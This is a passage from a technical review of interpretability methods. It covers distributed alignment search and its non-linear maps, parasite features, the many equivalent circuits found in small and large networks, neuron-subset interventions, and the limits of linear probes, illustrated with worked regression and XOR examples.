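*Distributed alignment search*, which Atticus Geiger and others developed, learns the map from examples. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates to reserve for each variable. The search starts from an arbitrary rotation. In each round, it takes a base and a source, rotates both hidden states, copies the reserved coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the algorithm's answer for the same swap and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error, leaving the network's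 weights unchanged. After many rounds, the researcher measures the accuracy on new pairs.

The algorithm under test supplies the correct answers for this search, so the search favors maps that make the network fit that algorithm. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence when the map has more freedom.

### Why recodings always tie

In the table, w and 1/w give the same predictions in both directions, and this is true in general. Let an algorithm compute an intermediate v = f(x) and an output g(x, v), and let c be any one-to-one function of v, such as the reciprocal. A recoded algorithm stores u = c(v), and its last step undoes the recoding before it does anything else, so its output is g(x, c⁻¹(u)). For a base b and a source s, the original algorithm predicts g(b, f(s)) after the swap. The recoded algorithm predicts

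g(b, c⁻¹(c(f(s)))) = g(b, f(s)).

The two therefore agree for every pair of inputs. In the network, the swap copies part of one hidden state into another. The experimenter never has to write down a value for v or c(v), so the network's output after the swap does not depend on which algorithm is being tested. Both algorithms get the same accuracy, whether that is 100% or 60%.

This proof requires that the alignment may absorb the recoding. Besides the map that picks out part of the hidden state, a full alignment includes a rule for translating the contents of that part into a value of the variable. To go from w to 1/w, we change the rule and leave everything else alone. Distributed alignment search permits this because, as Sutter and colleagues note, it mostly ignores how the rule works and fixes only how to read the output. A researcher could insist that the reserved coordinate be proportional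 to the variable, and then w and 1/w would no longer tie. But it would be the reading of the stored numbers that separated them, as with a probe, and the swaps would contribute nothing. (Interventions that add to stored numbers do depend on the scale of those numbers.)

### When the map does the computing

The proof also covers algorithms with several variables, as long as each is recoded separately. If a recoding mixes variables, the result depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss such a case in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, so the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm stores whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Another circuit stores the answer and whether the first pair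 matches, then copies the answer to the output. Both systems store the same information, because the answer and the first pair's result together determine whether the second pair matches.

Suppose the first pair in the base input matches and the second does not, so the answer is no. If we swap in "does not match" for the first pair, neither pair matches in the natural algorithm, and it outputs yes. In the other circuit, overwriting the first item leaves the finished answer at no. But a map could convert that circuit's two items into the natural algorithm's variables, make the swap there, and convert back. Converting back requires recomputing the finished answer, which becomes yes, so the circuit passes even though the map made a comparison that the circuit did not make at that stage.

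Something similar can happen with the regression. Suppose a network holds w, x₁ and x₂ and answers w·x₂, so the base (3, 2, 5) gives 15. If swaps can only copy these three numbers unchanged, no swap turns 15 into 12, and the proposal that the network uses x₂/x₁ fails. If the map instead turns (w, x₁, x₂) into (x₂/x₁, w·x₁, x₁), the base becomes (2.5, 6, 2). Swapping in the source's ratio of 2 gives (2, 6, 2), which converts back to w = 3, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4. The network then answers 3·4 = 12, exactly as an algorithm based on x₂/x₁ would. This works for every pair of inputs in which x₁ is not zero.

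Sutter and colleagues prove that an unrestricted map can do this for any algorithm. Their Theorem 1 covers all swaps that use values some input actually produces, and it rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. Texts satisfy this, since each is a finite string of symbols.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights satisfy this with probability 1, if they calculate with exact numbers.
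3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and enough numbers per layer to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, some alignment map makes the network match the algorithm after every such swap. The proof builds the map layer by layer, but a single swap illustrates the idea. The inputs form a list, so only countably many hidden states can occur, while one coordinate can take uncountably many values. The map can therefore give every hidden state a different value in every coordinate, so that any single coordinate identifies the whole input. We reserve one coordinate for the variable. After a swap between different inputs, this coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base,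 and together they determine the algorithm's answer.

No single input produces such a mixture of coordinates, so we can still choose which hidden state the mixture maps back to. We choose one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. A whole region of hidden states gives that answer, by the third assumption and because small changes to a hidden state have small effects. We can therefore always pick a state that isn't already used, which keeps the map one-to-one.

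If we round the numbers in the regression so that the inputs can be listed, an unrestricted map can send the mixture of our base and source to a hidden state that outputs 5 when the proposed variable is w, or to one that outputs 12 when it is x₂/x₁. The map is then in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so a perfect score under an unrestricted map is not evidence for either proposal.

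### Near-perfect scores from untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments with three types of map. The identity map selects individual numbers from the hidden state. The linear map rotates or reflects the hidden state before selecting from it, and the non-linear map instead passes it through a separate neural network in which every step is reversible.

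In Sutter and colleagues' main task, a network compared two pairs of objects, with each object represented by a list of four numbers. The network was small, with three hidden layers of 16 numbers each, and was not a sequence model. It answered more than 99% of cases correctly. The researchers tested one algorithm that stores whether each pair matches and another that stores this only for the first pair. With linear maps, the accuracy of both algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that these variables are no longer available there in a simple form. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer.

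When the method was applied to networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy for the algorithm that stores both comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. An untrained network has learned no algorithm for the task, so most of this score must come from the map.

The same thing happened with language models. After a text that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores one variable, which records whether the person introduced first or second is the giver, and then names the other person. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four public language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, yet with non-linear maps the algorithm aligned perfectly with the untrained versions of all four. In the largest model,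 which begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, a complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's progress and came close to perfect only at the end.

These untrained networks violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem did not predict their scores. But the network's ability to solve the task matters mainly for runs without a swap, where the map cannot change the output. The accuracy score concerns runs with a swap, where the map can supply an answer the network could not have computed.

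One algorithm for the two-pairs task stores a copy of the first object, and its accuracy stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. The hidden states probably contained the information, since Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 inputs and no two gave the same hidden state. When they trained the map on only 1,000 swaps, it matched more than 99% of them, but with 1,280,000 training swaps it could not exceed 55% even on those swaps. A suitable map may well exist but be too complicated for the reversible network to represent.

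### Does generalisation pick out the right map?

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that a map exists. They describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, meaning that it fits particular cases without capturing anything that applies to others. A learned map has to work on new swaps. In the main language-model experiment, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, they could distinguish the trained 410-million-parameter model, which had learned the task, from the untrained one. Even a complex map failed on the untrained model, while on the trained model the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

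Geiger and colleagues centre their response on generalisation. They connect the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system runs almost any program. They accept the theorem and define implementation relative to a chosen class of maps. They note that even a contrived map gives perfect control over a fixed network on a fixed set of inputs. But such a map may lack explanatory value, because we usually want an explanation to predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training. For instance, we expect a child who has learned to compare two relations to do so with arrows as well as with faces.

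They also suggest that the contrived maps are hard to find and write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. The experiments support this only for the algorithm that copies the first object. For the other algorithms, reversible networks learned maps that scored close to 100% on swaps not used in training.

Testing on new inputs also has a limit that better data cannot remove. It can expose a map that has memorised its examples, but not one that converts one correct method into another. This harder case applies here because the methods being compared are all correct for the same task. For example, the map that makes a network using w look like one using x₂/x₁ follows from the identity w·x₂ = (x₂/x₁)·y₁, so it works just as well on inputs that nobody has tried.

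### What restricted maps can and cannot exclude

A second reply is that the test remains informative if the map is simple. The best evidence is an experiment in which Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer. The task involves three comparisons, P, Q and R, each of which is true if two lists of numbers are equal. The output is "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is logically the same as "Q and (P or R)". One algorithm stores "P and Q" and "Q and R", and the other stores "Q" and "P or R".

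Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold one algorithm's variables in the second layer, and others to hold its rival's. They then froze the networks and tested both algorithms on each.

| Variables the network was trained to hold | Map | "P and Q", "Q and R" | "Q", "P or R" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | identity or linear | perfect | about 75% |
| "Q", "P or R" | identity or linear | about 65% | perfect |
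| either pair | non-linear | perfect or nearly so | perfect or nearly so |

With simple maps, swaps identified the right intermediates in both cases. This shows that the test can work, but the conditions were favourable because training had placed the variables in fixed groups of numbers that even the identity map could select. A network trained only to give correct answers may not arrange its variables this way.

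Simple maps can also miss variables that a network uses. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Róbert Csordás and others on small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, which linear maps do not capture. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such variable in a large pretrained language model. Linear maps may therefore be a reasonable first choice there, but a low score under them does not prove that a variable is absent.

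Requiring the map to be linear does not always exclude the wrong quantity either. Suppose the regression network holds log w, log x₁ and log x₂, and adds the first and last. Division is now subtraction, so the conversion to x₂/x₁ is linear: (log x₂ − log x₁, log w + log x₁, log x₁). The swap again gives 12, and the network passes as one that uses x₂/x₁. No rotation of the three logarithms makes it pass, so allowing only rotations would reject x₂/x₁ in this example. Rotating so that one coordinate follows log x₂ − log x₁ splits the change equally between log x₂ and log x₁. The network no longer uses log x₁, so the answer is 13.4.

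Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the problem also occurs in language models. They begin with an imaginary model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly. It also stores a gender number, −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, which no later layer reads. Another number, n, controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". The hidden state, written as (gender, n), is (−1, −1) for a sentence about a man and (1, −1) for one about a woman. A linear map that replaces n with n minus the gender number turns the man's state into (−1, 0). Swapping in the woman's gender gives (1, 0), and reversing the map gives (1, 1), so the model now chooses "are". Gender appears to control whether the verb is plural only because the map mixed the gender number into n.

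Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a *parasite feature*. It requires one direction in the hidden states that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. If the groups of inputs are tight and far enough apart, an invertible linear map can always combine the two directions, even if the network never does. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, so allowing only rotations doesn't guarantee that parasite features are excluded. The separating direction may carry information that the network uses for other purposes, so the problem is broader than earlier cases where a swap activated a normally dormant pathway.

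Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a more worrying example in arithmetic, because researchers had considered the proposed variable plausible. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so swapping the second sum's carry value into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable. But when the researchers allowed slightly more freedom, by following the rotation with any invertible linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates, the swaps worked well.

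To test whether the model uses the two coordinates they had found, the researchers removed both. Accuracy on ordinary sums was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.1% after removing two random coordinates, so the model can evidently add without the two they had found. In the plane of those two coordinates, sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For a variable that the model does use, whether a subject is singular or plural, the two directions were not perpendicular in this way, and the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their outputs. The same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no real carry would do. Removal alone would not be conclusive, because networks can compensate for missing parts, but together these results make it unlikely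 that the swaps identified the model's own carry.

These checks can expose some false matches, but they do not determine which class of maps is right. *Parasite Features* requires judging whether two directions are causally independent in the model, but defines that independence only informally. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the system and the task, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues also recommend deciding case by case. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms can fit one network even when the class is fixed. An accuracy score should therefore be reported with the class of maps used and the scores of rival algorithms under the same class. If w scored 100% with rotations as the maps and x₂/x₁ scored 60%, that would favour w over x₂/x₁, though not over 1/w. If both scored 100% with reversible networks as the maps, the result would favour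 neither.

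## Counting the explanations that pass the same tests

So far, each test has compared one proposed algorithm with one or two rivals. In a very small network, researchers can instead list every explanation of a given type, test them all and count how many pass. Méloux and colleagues did this with multi-layer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A multi-layer perceptron is a simple network that takes in the whole input at once and passes it through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result.

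Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In one search, they first looked for where the network computes XOR. They deleted some of its units and connections and checked whether the remainder, the circuit, still gave the right answer for all four possible inputs. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every unit in the circuit, and kept each complete set of gates that matched the units' values as a *reading* of the circuit. This tiny network had 85 circuits that gave perfect answers, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

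In the other search, they began with an algorithm and used interchange interventions to test each possible location of its variables in the network. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and still found 159 mappings onto the network that scored perfectly. This count includes only minimal mappings, which stop working if any part is removed.

### How one circuit gets several readings

A made-up circuit shows where the extra readings come from. It has two inner units, P and Q, and outputs 1 if P − Q is greater than 0.3.

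| Inputs | P | Q | P − Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| exactly one 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

To read P as a logic gate, we have to decide which of its values count as 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, P counts as 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. With a cut-off of 0.8, P counts as 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. Q is an AND gate with a cut-off of 0.5 and an OR gate with one of 0.1.

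If P is OR and Q is AND, the output "P and not Q" gives XOR. If P is AND and Q is OR, "Q and not P" also gives XOR. The last gate isn't fully determined either. When P is OR and Q is AND, Q is never 1 while P is 0, so "P XOR Q" fits the four inputs as well as "P and not Q" does. The same applies when P and Q are swapped, so this circuit has four readings, and the number grows as units are added.

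In this example, swapping values between inputs identifies the right explanation. Suppose exactly one input is 1, and we copy in the value that P takes when both inputs are 1. P − Q becomes 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the output stays at 1, as it should if P is OR, because P was already 1. If P were AND and Q were OR, both would now be 1 and the output should fall to 0. A second swap identifies the last gate. If both inputs are 0 and we copy in the value that Q takes when both are 1, P − Q is −0.7 and the output is 0. This agrees with "P and not Q", while under "P XOR Q" the output should be 1.

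But more than one explanation can pass the swaps, as all 159 mappings did. One reason is that a variable can be in more than one place. If a unit in the second layer copies the value of a unit in the first, either unit can stand for the variable.

### Recodings do not explain the numbers

A variable that is always 0 or 1 can be recoded only by swapping the two values, for example by storing "neither input is 1" instead of "at least one input is 1". Méloux and colleagues did not count these swaps. Counting them would have doubled the number of readings for each inner unit, so a circuit with three inner units would have had eight times as many. The explanations they counted therefore differ in more than how single variables are coded.

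Some of these explanations may still agree on what information the network as a whole encodes. In the example, P and Q together show whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. This is true whichever unit is assigned OR and whichever is assigned AND, because the two assignments differ only in what each unit contributes. That difference matters for the claim that P encodes OR, but much less for the claim that the layer encodes how many inputs are 1.

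### What makes the number rise or fall

The counts grow quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers, the median of one count rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median of another from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several Boolean functions together lowered the counts but did not eliminate the problem. The counts probably fell because units that serve several outputs have to meet more conditions. In a check on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they found 3,209 circuits that passed.

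*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) looks more closely at when equivalent circuits appear, again in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers led to many more of them. Task complexity was also a strong predictor. As the tasks became simpler, the networks settled on one causal pathway, but the number of redundant circuits rose. This is consistent with Méloux and colleagues finding fewer circuits when a network had several functions to learn. It also suggests that many circuits can coexist with a single pathway, so a large count need not mean that the network has many ways of solving the task.

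### Are the tests too lax?

These numbers could be due to weak tests. A piece of the network has to get only four answers right to pass as a circuit for XOR. All 85 circuits get all four right, so raising the required accuracy cannot separate them, but additional tests might.

In experiments on another small XOR network, two of its circuits gave perfect answers. Neither noisy inputs nor inputs far outside the usual range clearly separated them. Changing units inside each circuit and checking whether the full network responded in the same way slightly favoured one of the two. The clearest difference came from treating the circuit as one block and the rest of the network as another, then exchanging the values of whole blocks between a normal input and a corrupted one. If a circuit is complete, the rest of the network should not be able to produce the right answer without it. The same circuit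 did better on this test. But the test only identified a set of units, and several ways of choosing the connections between them had the same score.

Stricter tests therefore rule out some explanations but may still leave more than one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know which variable the network uses, though Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict and control the network.

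### Choosing the smallest explanation

A common way to break such ties is to prefer the explanation with the fewest parts. This sparsity rule is convenient, but it can fail even in small networks. Several circuits can tie for the smallest size, and the smallest circuit can misdescribe how the network works, as in the earlier example where two units copied the same input and the correct explanation included both.

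Another approach is to train the network to be sparse, in the hope of leaving fewer alternative explanations. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* tests a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero, and a method that makes sets of weights perpendicular. Both correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

The rule does not do much better in a pretrained language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, for circuits that choose the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. An automatic search learned which connections between components to leave on, with rewards for correct answers, for using few connections and for leaving the other connections unable to do the task. Connections that were off contributed zero.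 The researchers then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500. Both produced the right name every time, and removing either one left the rest of the model performing close to chance. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. That is about twice the 46 expected from two random selections of the same sizes. Eight other benchmark tasks also yielded pairs of accurate circuits with little overlap, between 5% and 11%.

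Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. If each connection adds its own amount to the score for the right answer, many different selections of connections will have nearly the same total. With contributions of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a total of 5 can come from 1 and 4 or from 2 and 3, two selections that share no connections. The number of possible selections grows so fast with the number of connections that such matches become unavoidable. Small differences between the totals don't change the answer as long as the right one leads by a large enough margin. The proof assumes that effects are approximately linear, and it concerns only totals, so it does not imply that the selections compute different things.

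Part of the non-uniqueness came from the loose standard these circuits had to meet. They only had to give the right name a higher probability than the other name in the sentence. Chen and colleagues used a different search method to compare this standard with a stricter one, which required circuits to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. The overlap between the least similar circuits was 6% under the looser standard and 34% under the stricter one, which is still far from agreement on one circuit.

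The circuits may also work in more similar ways than their low overlap suggests. Over 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits had 11 connections in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Those 11 alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues then reduced them to three, which form a single path from the input through two components to the output and still reached 86.7% accuracy. Removing these three connections from the earlier circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, about as good as guessing. In new searches without the three, accuracy never rose above 80%.

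Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no connection is indispensable. They could remove any one of the three from the full model with almost no loss. When they split the task in two by the order of the names, they also found accurate circuits for each half that avoided all three. These results are evidence against a single essential core, but on the whole task, circuits that looked almost entirely different relied heavily on the same short path.

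The search method also warrants some caution because it has about 32,500 switches to set, which gives it a lot of freedom, like the flexible alignment maps in the previous section. A selection that can do the task while everything else is off may not be the part the model relies on when everything is on.

### Many circuits or many algorithms

The number of circuits a search finds doesn't show how many different intermediates a network uses. Suppose a network that predicts y₂ = w·x₂ computes w twice, in separate places, and uses both copies. If either copy is good enough alone, a search will find two circuits with no connections in common, but both store w. Now suppose another network also has two separate routes, but one stores w and the other stores x₂/x₁. A search will again find two circuits with no connections in common, but these use different intermediates.

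The XOR study found 85 circuits, which are different candidate locations for the computation, and an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, which are different interpretations of what the units compute. Only the readings bear directly on which variable the network encodes. Researchers studying large models have mostly counted circuits, so they need a further test to show whether those circuits differ in what they compute.

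Results on XOR may also not apply to sequence models. The order in which a sequence model receives its items rules out some intermediates at some positions, and an XOR network has no such constraint. A sequence task can also have millions of possible inputs instead of four, so a false explanation has many more chances to fail. But a language model has far more parts that could form a circuit, and in the small networks, more parts meant more explanations.

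*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a sequence task. Each sequence has five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target word. The study used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. The task was the same for every band, so there was no obvious reason for a model to need a different algorithm for each.

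To find circuits, they used ACDC, a standard method that tests each connection in turn. It replaces the value a connection carries with the value it would carry on a corrupted sequence, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If the prediction hardly changes, ACDC deletes the connection. They ran ACDC three times for each condition, with new words and sequences each time, and obtained 75 circuits.

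The first two columns of figures give the overlap between circuits as a share of all the connections in either one. For the last column, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in only one condition, added them to the core of connections common to all five conditions, and measured how much the accuracy rose. The column gives the average rise on the other conditions as a share of the rise on the condition the connections came from.

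| Model size (parameters) | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Benefit to other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% |
| 160 million | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% |
| 410 million | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |

In the largest model, a circuit extracted for rare words and one extracted for common words shared only about a third of their connections. This is weak evidence that the model handles the two kinds of word differently, because circuits extracted for the same kind of word differed almost as much. Only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three extractions for the same kind of word. The circuits performed equally well on each other's test data, with accuracy between 99% and 102% of the original. Connections that seemed specific to one kind of word helped nearly as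 much with the others.

The common core was incomplete in the larger models. In the largest, it achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But adding the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest. Several connections were apparently interchangeable, and the method did not always keep the same ones.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also partly identify the algorithm. Transformers can copy a sequence in two steps. One attention component adds to each position a record of the item before it. Another finds the earlier position whose record matches the current item, and copies the item at that position. Components with these two attention patterns were concentrated in the common core, so the 75 circuits are plausibly different selections from one underlying mechanism.

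A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the sequence, and after another, it had to ignore the sequence and give a memorised answer. They first removed components from six of these models and confirmed that the rules relied on different parts. The same procedure then found differences in both structure and function. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the five Pythia models gave the same pattern as the copying task.

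Some of the evidence for a single mechanism is weaker than the rest. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the connections in the others. Their explanation seems reasonable, and the gap did not recur in the same form on the agreement task, but the gap still means that the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

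They also copied the hidden state at the last position from a sequence in one band to a sequence in another. In all but the smallest model, the prediction followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. However, in the later layers that state may already contain the answer, and copying the answer would change the prediction in this way whether or not the two sequences used the same intermediates.

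Their results also show that an accuracy score can depend heavily on which connections count as part of the circuit. Many earlier studies kept every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, even those the search had not selected. For the common core, this raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A circuit that looks sufficient under this looser rule may be missing most of what it needs.

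### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

Researchers often support a claim about a model by changing a group of neurons, the individual units in its layers, and showing that the answer changes. In an example from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, the language model Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks how much of such a group is necessary. He tested groups of 12 neurons in smaller models rather than Goodfire's group. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so he could test every one.

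His main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model that stops after the first step will answer "Simba". For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with the ones they take when the model is asked only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the first-step answer on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

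The whole group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. Among the questions where the full group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference for 3 out of 10 in Qwen, 7 out of 10 in Llama and 7 out of 8 in Gemma.

These alternatives can share the same algorithm and even the same intermediates. Yavuz found that the effects of the neurons roughly add up, with somewhat diminishing returns, and that the median effect of a full group was between 1.5 and 1.9 times what it took to change the preference. When a group's effect is much larger than necessary, separate subsets of the group can each be enough. Such subsets should be more common when the model is less sure of its answer, since a smaller effect is then sufficient. Yavuz found them for 13 of the 15 questions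 on which the right answer had a small lead, and for 4 of the 13 on which it had a large one. This comparison is only suggestive, because he chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results and the questions also differed in other ways.

It is also uncertain whether the neurons store "Simba" in particular. When Yavuz copied in values from an unrelated two-step question, the right answer still lost about 85% to 92% of its lead. Much of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the right answer, and only part from supplying the other one.

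A simpler experiment on Qwen3-0.6B shows that a model can depend on neurons that don't encode which answer is right. The model had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero did almost nothing. The effects of the 12 neurons added up almost perfectly, and the same group worked on new questions. By the usual standards, these results are good evidence that the neurons matter. But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had taken on questions about other capitals, the lead barely changed. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so they could not indicate which capital was right.

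## Reading quantities out of trained networks

Yavuz tested neurons by changing their values, but most claims that a sequence model encodes a particular variable rest at least partly on probes.

### What a probe's score measures

R² compares the probe's errors with those of a constant guess. If w is spread evenly between −0.75 and 0.75, guessing 0 every time gives a mean squared error of 0.1875. A probe with a mean squared error of 0.01875 removes 90% of that error, so its R² is 0.9.

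The score depends on the researcher's choices, such as the number of examples, as well as on the network. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) fitted linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from language models' 4,096-dimensional hidden states. The stimuli covered only 26 different values, and R² was 1.0 at every layer. With so many more weights than values, a linear probe can usually fit any 26 targets, including random ones, so Cacioli could not use the score to choose a layer.

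The kind of function the probe may use matters even more. If any function were allowed, the natural score would be *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the quantity. This score is the same for a ratio r as for 1/r, whatever the network stores. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, so that the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A hidden state that holds r removes all of it, and so does one that holds 1/r, since 1, 0.5 and 0.25 identify the same three cases. A noisier hidden state that leaves us unsure whether r is 2 or 4 leaves us equally unsure whether 1/r is 0.5 or 0.25.

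Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew a more awkward conclusion from the same principle. Processing an input cannot add information about a quantity, and it loses none if different inputs always produce different hidden states. The hidden states for a sentence then contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. For the series y = wx, the input determines w as soon as y₁ has arrived, so any network that keeps its inputs distinct has complete information about w, even if its weights are random. Such networks can still differ in how easily a reader can extract w. Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but did not offer one.

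*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to the functions a reader is allowed to use. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but someone who cannot decrypt it can use almost none of it. The measure equals mutual information when the reader may use any function. If the reader may use only linear functions, with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it equals R² multiplied by the variance of the target.

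Probing can separate r from 1/r only if the probe is restricted. A probe that can recover either one from the hidden state can also recover the other if it is allowed to take a reciprocal. A linear probe cannot take a reciprocal, so its scores for the two can differ.

### How the range of the data decides the result

How much they differ depends on the range of r. Suppose a network stores r itself, in one number, and r is uniform between 1 and 2. The best straight line for predicting 1/r from r has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of r, and it explains

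R² = Cov(r, 1/r)² / (Var(r) · Var(1/r)).

The average of r is 1.5 and the average of 1/r is ln 2 = 0.6931. Since r times 1/r is always 1, the covariance is 1 − 1.5 × 0.6931 = −0.0397. The variances are 0.0833 and 0.01955, so R² is 0.97. A researcher who probed this network for 1/r would find 1/r encoded almost perfectly, although the network holds r. R² is symmetric in the two variables, so a probe for r would get the same score on a network that holds 1/r.

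| Range of r | Variance of 1/r explained by a line in r | With an r² term added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 to 2 | 57% | 82% |
| 0.01 to 2 | 20% | 37% |

The curve 1/r is nearly straight between 1 and 2 but bends sharply between 0.1 and 2, where a line explains only 57%. The network is the same in every row, so whether the two codes look different depends on the test data. In the last column, a slightly more flexible probe closes much of the gap. A real hidden state may contain curved functions of r alongside r, and a linear probe can combine these, so the codes may be harder to separate in practice than the middle column suggests.

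If the range of r includes zero, the variance of 1/r is infinite. Among 5,000 values of r drawn evenly between −0.75 and 0.75, the one closest to zero will typically be about 0.00015 away, and its reciprocal will be about 6,700 in size. A few series with r near zero would dominate any score for 1/r, so a low score on those data would be poor evidence that a network does not encode 1/r elsewhere.

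### Twenty-five transformers that multiply by w

Researchers had looked for the intermediates of regression before they systematically compared rival candidates. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) probed transformers that predicted y from several inputs. They tried to read both the weights and the *moment vector*, which with one input is the sum of the products xy. For the pairs (2, 6) and (1, 3), that sum is 15, and dividing it by the sum of the squared x values, 5, gives w = 3. The moments were readable from about layer 7 and the weights from about layer 12, the order one would expect if the network computed the weights from the moments. A small neural network read both better than a linear probe did.

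Kantamneni and colleagues focused mainly on the intermediate. They trained 25 transformers on y = wx, with one to five layers and hidden states of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 numbers, using 5,000 series that each had a different w. A linear probe cannot compute w = y/x from these data by itself. Both w and x are distributed symmetrically around zero, so no weighted sum of the x and y values correlates with w. If a linear probe recovers w from the network, the network must have computed something non-linear first.

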